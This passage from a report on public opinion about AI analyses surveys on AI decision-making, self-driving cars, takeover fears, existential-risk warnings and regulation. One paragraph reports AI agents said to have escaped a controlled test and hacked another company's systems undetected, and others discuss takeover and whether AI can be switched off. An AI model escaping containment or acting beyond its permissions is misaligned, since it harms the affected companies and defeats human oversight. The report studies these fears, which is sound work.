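Objectivity and risk account for half of the variation between tasks. For a court judgment, the equation gives 14.8 + 66.8 − 46.9 = 34.7, but participants wanted only 21.6. They also wanted less AI than predicted in grading maths exams, choosing job candidates, grading essays and, by a small margin, determining creditworthiness. All five tasks involve judging another person. Participants wanted 15 to 19 points more than predicted where AI would work for the user, as in searching, programming or planning an investment.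 This suggests that people particularly dislike AI judging people, though there are only 17 tasks and they were grouped this way after the results were known.

The slider measured AI's share of the work, not who makes the final decision. An answer of 22 for court judgments could describe software that finds precedents for a human judge. The slider also made refusing AI entirely an extreme answer. Only 18% of the Swiss participants wanted no AI in choosing a job candidate, compared with at least 45% of Americans in the Rutgers survey. The difference in format may explain much of that gap.

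### When advice becomes a decision

A cleaner test of control keeps the task the same and varies AI's role in it. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) came close to this with a survey of 891 people from a German volunteer panel in autumn 2019. Each participant was randomly assigned to loans, hiring or medical treatment, and rated how threatening AI would be in four roles, from 1 (not threatening) to 5 (very threatening). In medicine, for example, AI could detect a disease, predict its course, recommend a treatment or decide on one. The table shows the average rating across three similarly worded statements for each role.

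| Field | Recognises | Predicts | Recommends | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Hiring | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Medical treatment | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

In every field, participants found AI most threatening when it made the decisions. They rated AI that decides as more threatening than AI that recommends, by 0.9 points for loans, 1.1 for hiring and 1.5 for medicine. They saw little threat in AI that recommends a treatment, but found AI that chooses one almost as threatening as AI that decides on loans.

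Threat ratings jump clearly only when AI makes the decision. People found AI that predicts an applicant's performance more threatening than AI that recommends whom to hire, even though recommending gives AI a larger role. Kieslich and colleagues hypothesize that people fear a loss of human autonomy. Their respondents were highly educated (82% had the highest German school certificate) and answered before ChatGPT was released.

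People may object to AI making decisions for reasons other than its mistakes. In a March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac asked Americans to suppose that AI had proved better than humans at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% preferred a combination of AI and a human, and 3% would rely on AI alone, as eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good* reports. This doesn't prove that they value human control for its own sake, because people can reasonably expect two readers to catch more than the better one would alone. It is harder to explain by accuracy why 80% in the same poll would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program supervised them directly, assigning tasks and setting schedules.

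### Cars that drive themselves

Drivers have long let software plan their route, but far fewer welcome a self-driving car, which also takes over the steering. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) reports that in a 2025 survey by AAA, a federation of American motor clubs, 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and six in ten were afraid to. Better safety systems were a priority for 78%, and self-driving was a priority for 13% (Carrier Management, 2025). Some safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, also take control from the driver, but only for a moment.

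In 2016, AAA found that 75% of U.S. drivers were afraid of self-driving cars. Drivers whose own cars had semi-autonomous features trusted these features more than other drivers did, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Experience may have reassured them, or people who already trusted the technology may have been more likely to buy it.

South Koreans were more welcoming. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2025) reports a July 2019 online survey of 2,000 adults about the introduction of driverless cars and about travelling in one. Average acceptance was 1.28 on a scale from −5 to +5. When participants were asked to imagine that they drove a taxi for a living, their support for driverless taxis averaged 5.24 on a scale from 1 to 11, just below the midpoint. Their general acceptance would be about 7.3 on that scale.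 Some resistance to self-driving cars therefore seems to be more about jobs than about who controls the car. The survey didn't cover cars that only assist the driver, so it can't show how much acceptance falls when the car takes over.

### Takeover as the end of a scale

If people mainly object to AI making final decisions, a single preference for human control would explain both why they tolerate a map app and why they fear an AI takeover. A map app is a tool, because the driver can ignore its route. Software that ranks job applicants is an adviser to the recruiter, and software that rejects applicants on its own is a decision-maker. Takeover would be the extreme of this scale, since AI systems would decide everything important and nobody could overrule them. The two attitudes would then be consistent, and neither would have to come from misjudging a probability.

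The German results on deciding and recommending support this argument, but other German ratings fit it less well. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, participants rated AI that decides on hiring and firing about as personally risky as AI that humans can no longer control. If fear grew with AI's control, they should have rated loss of control far riskier than a decision about one job. The ratings were quick reactions, but both were well below the maximum, so participants had room to rate loss of control higher.

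Everyday products also make more decisions than the argument implies. A social media feed selects what a person sees without anyone approving each choice. Brauner's participants rated AI that "controls what messages we receive" almost as risky as uncontrollable AI, yet people scroll through such feeds every day. It may well be that people react to losing control when they notice it, and that a feed feels like a tool because the user does the scrolling. But this defense makes the argument harder to test, because almost any popular product could count as one in which people feel in control.

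"Control" also has two meanings here, personal control and human control. In the 1978 psychometric study, it meant whether a person's own skill could prevent harm. Job applicants, parole applicants and taxi passengers have little control of that kind, whether a human or a program is in charge. People who want a human in charge must therefore want something else, such as someone who will listen or someone to hold responsible. A takeover would remove both kinds of control, and the loss of either could frighten people.

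Giving AI authority also differs from losing authority to it, because a bank that lets software refuse loans can reverse that decision, but by definition people could not easily reverse a takeover. Specialists disagree about whether they could always stop an AI system. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 41% of AI experts who were less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise very capable AI, agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 15% of those familiar with it. A person who believes AI can always be turned off can oppose AI judges without fearing a takeover.

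### Whether the same people hold both worries

If one preference explains both attitudes, the people who most dislike AI making decisions should also tend to fear takeover most. None of these studies directly measured both attitudes in the same people, but some come close to doing so.

Park and colleagues measured perceived risk by how much people agreed that a future dominated by AI robots would be a disaster for humanity and that intelligent robots can be daunting. People who agreed more were only slightly less willing to accept driverless cars. The correlation appears to be about −0.16 (the paper prints −1.55, which is impossible for a correlation). Even participants with above-average fear accepted the cars on balance, scoring 1.05 compared with 1.76 for the rest. In the full regression, the effect of perceived risk shrank to −0.045 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for perceived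 benefit and 0.27 for a positive image of robots. The regression may understate the effect of fear, because fear of robots overlaps with a negative image of them and a measure with only two statements is imprecise.

Michel and Siegrist's results are consistent with this. They asked people whether AI can intentionally do bad things and give wrong advice, roughly what someone who fears a hostile AI must believe. These beliefs had no significant effect on how much AI people wanted in the 17 tasks, but people who thought AI was fair, trustworthy and able to assess its own decisions wanted more of it. People can believe that AI is able to do bad things without expecting it to, so these questions measure fear of takeover only loosely.

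CBS News found that people who didn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to say that the military should not use it to analyse intelligence. Analysis leaves the decision to people, so this looks more like general wariness of AI than an objection to giving it control.

General wariness about AI is a problem for any such test, because fear of AI decisions and fear of takeover would probably correlate even if control had nothing to do with it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined Americans' answers to eight worries about AI into one scale with a reliability of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between any two worries. They included an AI robot recommending cancer treatment, but also criminals using AI-generated calls to obtain credit card numbers. The criminals' calls don't involve giving AI authority over anything,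 so a preference for human control can't fully explain why the worries correlate. To support the control argument, the correlation between fear of AI decisions and fear of takeover would have to remain after accounting for how much people worry about AI in general.

Kieslich and colleagues ran a partial check of this kind, testing how well the threat people saw in each of the four roles predicted their fear. A model that gave all four roles equal weight fitted about as well as one that let the weights differ, so they detected no special link between fear and AI that decides. But the four threat ratings were highly correlated, which makes any real difference hard to detect.

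Weak correlations across individuals don't refute the control argument. Bronfman and colleagues pointed out that differences between hazards and differences between people can have separate explanations. A wish for human control might lead nearly everyone to dislike AI decisions and fear takeover, while individuals differ in their fear of takeover because some think it impossible. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) adds that averages can hide groups of people with quite different combinations of worries about AI.

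### Distrust, competence and being treated as a person

In every decision on the Rutgers list, an institution such as an employer, a bank or a parole board would use AI on someone with less power. People may object to what the institution would do with AI. In a poll conducted from 13 to 15 May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of US adults thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. The same share thought the companies wanted to replace human workers, although 68% also said they were trying to make tasks easier.

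In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 Americans described their fears of AI. Lost jobs came up 144 times, irresponsible use (for example, by countries or businesses) 66 times, and AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times. Quinnipiac likewise found in September that more Americans are chiefly worried about human misuse than about autonomous AI. Distrust could even explain fear of takeover, if people expect reckless companies to build AI they can't control. It would then account for both attitudes, as the control argument does.

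Confidence in AI also seems to depend partly on who is in power. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45% to 56%. The presidency changed hands during that period. Changes in AI itself over the same period would not obviously push the two parties in opposite directions.

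Yet in Switzerland, Michel and Siegrist found no significant direct effect of institutional trust on how much AI involvement people wanted. The effect was indirect: people who trusted AI providers and regulators wanted more AI involvement because they also trusted AI itself more. Distrust of companies and distrust of government are also different attitudes. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that Americans who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less supportive of regulating it, while those who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive. An experiment could separate distrust from the wish for human control by varying both who runs a system and whether a human or AI makes the final decision. Someone who objects to an employer's AI only because they distrust the employer should also object to its human recruiters.

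People may also think that AI is bad at making these decisions. In the radiology survey, 47% thought that a computer could not compete with a specialist doctor, and 27% disagreed. Gallup reports that the view that AI is worse than people at making hiring recommendations had hardly changed in 2026. Doubts like these are a good reason to keep AI out of parole hearings, but they can't easily explain fear of takeover. An incompetent AI system could do a lot of damage by accident, but a system would have to be extremely capable to overpower humanity.

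Another reason people refuse AI decisions is that they want to be treated as a person, which has little to do with takeover. In the radiology survey, 93% said this was important in healthcare, more than agreed on almost anything else. A patient can want a doctor to explain a diagnosis without believing that the software is dangerous or even wrong. If competence and personal treatment matter most to people, they refuse AI judges and fear AI takeover for largely separate reasons.

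## How warnings and incidents change what people fear

Few people have knowingly lost a job offer to biased software, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. People know about both dangers mainly from news reports, films and conversation. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and six colleagues, examines how such second-hand information shapes fear. It aims to explain why some hazards that specialists consider minor cause great alarm, while some serious ones cause little.

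Social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and conversation raise or lower public concern about a hazard. It can start with an accident, a scientific finding or just a warning. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends each pick out part of the information, interpret it and pass it on. Concern tends to grow when coverage is heavy and dramatic, when experts contradict one another in public, and when the language has frightening associations.

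People then decide what the event means. Slovic argued in 1987 that they can see an accident as a warning of worse to come. A train wreck may kill many people but disturb few others, because most people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody controls the technology.

The public reaction has effects of its own. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, killed no one at the time, and specialists expected few if any later cancer deaths. But it led to stricter regulation, more expensive reactors and stronger opposition to nuclear power. Such effects can reach people and companies far from the original event and become news themselves. Kasperson and colleagues compared them to ripples from a stone dropped into a pond.

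The theory can fit almost any outcome, since researchers can describe strong concern as amplified and weak concern as muted. Both words also imply that there is a correct level of concern. Accident records provide that level for cars, but no such records exist for AI takeover. The theory can therefore help explain how fear of takeover spreads, but it can't show whether that fear is excessive.

### Why takeover warnings travel

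An AI takeover is easy to dread and has never happened, so even a minor incident can look like an early sign of it. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) mentions one from summer 2026. OpenAI has said that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company knowing at first. Break-ins by human hackers are common and get little attention outside the companies concerned, but one by AI agents that escaped a test also suggests that their makers may not be able to contain the next ones.

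A biased hiring score gives journalists much less to report. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which could have an ordinary explanation, and the bias shows up only when someone compares many applicants. A faulty shopping recommendation usually costs the shopper a little money. Neither mistake looks like a warning to people who weren't involved.

Takeover also makes a better story. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books on superintelligence contain such vivid thought experiments that the subject becomes "a very easy thing to talk about", which doesn't mean that it is the greatest risk. *WHO and artificial intelligence* argues that academic and public debate mostly repeats "strong" narratives, such as superintelligence and extinction, and pays less attention to "weak" narratives about particular applications. Describing AI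 as if it were a person may also strengthen the takeover story, because it makes a hostile machine easier to imagine, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that researchers have yet to isolate this effect. These are expert judgments, and none of these works measured how far different stories spread.

The German ratings of possible AI futures fit the theory. The public rated uncontrollable AI as riskier than AI researchers did, but rated AI that favours certain groups as less risky. People may have heard a lot about runaway machines and little about biased software. The researchers may also know more about bias, or have professional reasons to play down loss of control.

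### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Takeover warnings might draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

Some versions of the complaint concern institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one in which talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment in AI. The paper responds that ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, that wouldn't by itself stop anyone from dealing with present harms. The paper accepts, though, that technology executives could distract from those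 harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

Another version is that individuals who read about extinction might worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

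- Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2 (May 2024) had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.
- Study 3 (June 2024) had 4,800 in the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

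Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The three main measures were AI's capability to cause each outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years, and its impact if it happened. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi measured only capability, by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" an outcome. They realised that this wording might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about the two separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

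The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four p-values would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if no effect were real. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

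| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
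| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

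Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one of the seven results for immediate harms was negative, the direction the distraction argument predicts. That result came from Study 2, where participants who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms lower, by 0.42 points out of ten. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment.

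Study 3 did not reproduce that drop, although it had more participants. Its p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which is consistent with a small drop but not with one of 0.42. The two results also differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the difference may come from the studies' designs. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British. Study 2 participants also rated only one statement of each kind, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them, which may have reminded them how many immediate harms there are.

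In Study 3, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and saw AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is as hard to take literally as the German ratings of human extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings support this if being worried means thinking a harm is likely.

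### What the headline experiments leave open

Participants could rate every danger as high as they liked, so rating one highly didn't force them to rate another lower. Attention is limited, and time spent reading about rogue AI leaves less for reading about biased hiring. The questionnaire also asked directly about immediate harms, which may have undone some of the distraction it was meant to detect by reminding participants of those harms. A better test would let people choose which articles to read, or ask them to name their worries without a list.

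A single survey also can't show whether an effect lasts, or what hundreds of headlines over several months would do. Extinction warnings had been in the news for about a year by early 2024, so many people in the group that read nothing must have heard them already, and the experiments measured only the effect of reading five more headlines.

They also did not test the institutional version of the complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A research council could move money from studies of bias to studies of takeover even if every voter stayed as worried about both as before.

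### An hour of argument at Harvard

A long, direct argument about takeover might persuade people more than five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

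Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Their confidence in their estimates also rose slightly, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

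| How much people had already heard about the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event seems to have persuaded mainly people who were new to the argument. The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the argument before. The decline among self-described experts comes from only two people. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who found the talk eye-opening might have remembered knowing less beforehand than they did.

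The audience was far from typical. People chose to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate was around 50% even before the talk. AI specialists who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though their question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Forty people completed only the first survey, and the average would be too high if sceptics were more likely to leave early or skip the second. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even anonymously.

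The Harvard survey is therefore better evidence about who changes their mind than about how much public opinion would shift. It also didn't ask about present harms, so it can't show whether the newcomers worried less about them afterwards.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. The warnings were hard to dismiss as hype because both researchers worked on the technology and Coxon had given up his job. Around the same time, reports of rogue AI agents made the warnings more concrete.

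In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 US adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Pollsters in two countries linked their findings to the warnings. Quinnipiac introduced its September results with the reports of rogue agents, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings in the United Kingdom.

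This is a rough natural test of what warnings do to public opinion. It has no control group, since nearly everyone could have heard the news. Midterm election campaigns and local disputes over data centres were also under way. Polls can measure a change only if they repeat the same question. YouGov's March 2026 poll, for example, asked about "a technology" ending the human race, so it can't extend YouGov's series on AI.

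### Attitudes that changed before autumn

Quinnipiac repeated a set of questions between April 2025 and March 2026. Its interviewers call randomly selected phone numbers, so the polls use probability samples. The figures are from Quinnipiac University (2026).

| Answer given by US adults | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% | +14 |
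| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% | +10 |
| Those leading AI development do not represent their interests | 37% | 47% | +10 |
| AI may make their own job obsolete (employed adults, very or somewhat concerned) | 21% | 30% | +9 |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 |
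| Businesses are not transparent enough about using AI | 73% | 76% | +3 |
| AI's information is trustworthy only some of the time or hardly ever | 75% | 76% | +1 |
| AI affects their day-to-day lives a lot or some | 53% | 50% | −3 |

The March survey of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If April's was similar, the margin for a change between the two surveys is about 4.7 points. The first four increases are well above that, and the increase in workers' worry about their own jobs also exceeds the wider margin for employed adults, about 6 points. The last three changes could be noise.

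People became more pessimistic about what AI will do, but they didn't trust its information less or feel that it affected them more. The largest increase was in expected job losses. Workers' concern about their own jobs was about the same in May 2023 (24%) and April 2025 (21%), so that worry seems to have grown mostly between the two recent polls. It is a more likely reason than fear of takeover for the greater pessimism about daily life, although the totals can't show whether the same people changed both answers.

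Some of the eleven-point increase in expected daily harm came as the share of people with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose eight points, from 54% to 62%.

YouGov recorded an earlier rise in the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Concern about extinction also rose between March and June 2025. Over the same period, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology rose from 45% to 50%. These other worries should have fallen if worry about extinction crowded them out. The answers about all three concerns came from the same two samples, so an unusually gloomy group of respondents in June could have raised them together.

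Semafor reported that answers to Gallup's question about whether AI does more harm than good had also become more negative by mid-2026. Answers to Pew's question about AI in daily life barely moved. Pew lets people answer "equally concerned and excited", and they can become somewhat more negative without changing that answer.

### What changed in September

In September 2026, after the warnings, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. The share was two points lower than in March, a change well within the margin of error. The share expecting more good than harm stayed at 34%.

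News about rogue agents and human extinction therefore did not visibly make people more or less negative about AI in their daily lives. They might have become less negative if fear of extinction had pushed smaller worries aside. The September result fits Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis, in which participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks fell on separate dimensions. But there is no Quinnipiac reading between March and September, so the figure could have fallen over the summer and risen again with the warnings.

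In Reuters/Ipsos polls, 36% of Americans said in August that AI was having a negative impact on society, and 39% said so in September. Reuters called the September figure a new high, but the series began only in March 2026. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the difference between them has a margin of about 4 points, and the 3-point rise may be due to chance.

Fear that AI threatens human survival is the attitude the warnings were most likely to affect, but it is also the hardest to track. Quinnipiac first asked about threats to human survival in September. YouGov has asked about extinction for longer, and the share of Americans choosing the most concerned answer was 18% in November 2023 and 16% in June 2025. YouGov measured the rise in concern among liberals from 2023, almost three years before the warnings, so its figures can't show how much of that rise came after them.

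Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI before September 2026. In June 2025, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (50% and 51%), according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. But when Quinnipiac University Poll asked about AI in general in March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The three polls asked different questions, so they don't form a trend, but the 21-point gap in March makes it unlikely that the autumn warnings created the 24-point gap in September.

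Social amplification may explain such gaps, because people judge a warning partly by who passes it on. Liberals and conservatives follow different media and trust different public figures, so one group could hear the same resignation described as alarming and the other as overblown. This is a guess, because none of these polls asked where people had heard the warnings or whom they believed.

The increase behind YouGov's headline about concerns "rising quickly" could reflect a difference in who was surveyed rather than a change of opinion. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,401 registered voters from 18 to 21 September, while several of YouGov's earlier AI surveys covered all adult citizens. Registered voters tend to be older and follow politics more closely.

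Later polls can be compared with a better baseline. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed roughly 1,300 US adults from a probability-based panel in February and March 2026, and again in June and July, using the same core questions about AI. A third round would allow a comparison with opinion less than two months before the September warnings. Until someone repeats a question about takeover in this way, polls can show that Americans were paying attention in September, but not how much more they feared takeover than in August.

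## What rules people want and whether policy should follow fear

Nearly all Americans want some rules for AI, regardless of how much the warnings of September 2026 frightened them. In that month's Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, and 74% called it very important. The question did not define guardrails, so people who want warning labels and people who want a ban could both agree. On a more specific question, 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not.

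Fear of extinction can't be the only reason people want independent standards. In the same poll, 25% of adults were not concerned about human survival. Since 86% of adults supported the standards, at least 44% of the unconcerned (11% of all adults) must have supported them. By the same arithmetic, at least 59% of the people who expect AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives did too.

Most heavy users of AI also want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 adult citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% thought it had done about the right amount and 8% too much. The share saying "too little" was highest, at 83%, among those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, but it was still 43% among those who expected a very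 positive one. When Annenberg repeated the question in June and July, 68% said "too little", a change within the margin of error. The share was 63% among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month and 71% among those who had not used it at all. Using AI without objecting is therefore a poor sign that someone is content with how the government regulates it.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

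Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said so, 27% called the pace about right and 8% called it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports almost the same answers from registered voters early in the year.

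Fewer people want development to stop. When a September Quinnipiac poll offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. A CBS News poll that month also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Questions with only two options produce larger majorities for caution. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed, even if that led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar split among registered voters, with eight in ten choosing a careful approach and two in ten choosing rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Neither question included the option that the present pace is fine, which 27% chose in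 the October poll. The Axios question also made speed less attractive by linking it to mistakes.

Support for a pause varies even more. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in summer 2025, 67% of 1,509 US adults wanted developers to pause, until there is stricter regulation, work on AI that does most tasks better than people. Another 16% were against this, and 17% were unsure. In Politico's September 2026 poll, according to The Express Tribune, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Among people who took a side, support was 81% in the first poll and 61% in the second.

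Differences in wording, unlike growing fear, can explain the lower figure in the later poll. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and gave no reason to oppose it. Politico gave a reason for each option. Respondents could say that AI is "good enough" and that a pause would reduce risks, or that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

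### How support changes with the alternative

The clearest evidence on how people choose between alternative policies comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation of advanced AI and so has a stake in the results. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely US voters from volunteer online panels to choose between pairs of policies. Voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%. However, they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

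The table sets these results beside the other polls on halting development.

| What people could choose instead of a halt | Support for a halt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simply opposing a pause | 67% | Verasight |
| No regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| Continuing, because of AI's benefits | 48% | The Express Tribune |
| Slowing down, or two other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
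| Mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |

The surveys differ somewhat in the kind of halt, the sample and the date, but support for a halt clearly falls when people can choose a milder form of control. Perhaps a fifth to a third of Americans prefer a halt to the milder options. Most of the others who accept a halt seem to be objecting to a lack of rules. Support for banning local data centres falls in the same way. In the institute's survey, 57% would ban them if the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% would if the alternative had guardrails.

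Voters chose standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the institute's wording probably raised support for standards. It described them as preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons or from evading human control, while the option without regulation made users responsible for any illegal activity. Fewer voters supported narrower single proposals, such as national-security testing by the federal government, which 59% supported and 23% opposed.

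The institute's highest figures come from statements that people could simply agree with. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The survey included no cost or explanation of how the switch would work, and few people would object to a safety device presented without a cost.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause on advanced AI since 2023, found that just under two-thirds of US adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Verasight found similar support for a pause, so the sponsor's position may not have distorted the result. But both polls asked about a pause by itself, and the table suggests that many of those supporters would accept something less than a pause.

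Fewer people support regulation when a survey question mentions a downside, though a majority usually still does. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 59% of US adults wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. That 59% is far lower than the 91% who told Quinnipiac that guardrails were important.

### Choosing between whole proposals

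Polls that ask about one rule at a time don't show how much people care about safety compared with, say, who writes the rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) examined this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary randomly. In December 2025 the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. It recruited them through online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

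Each proposal for regulating AI combined three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

This gives eight possible proposals. Participants saw nine pairs of them, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set, they read a short text about benefits and risks. They chose one proposal from every pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

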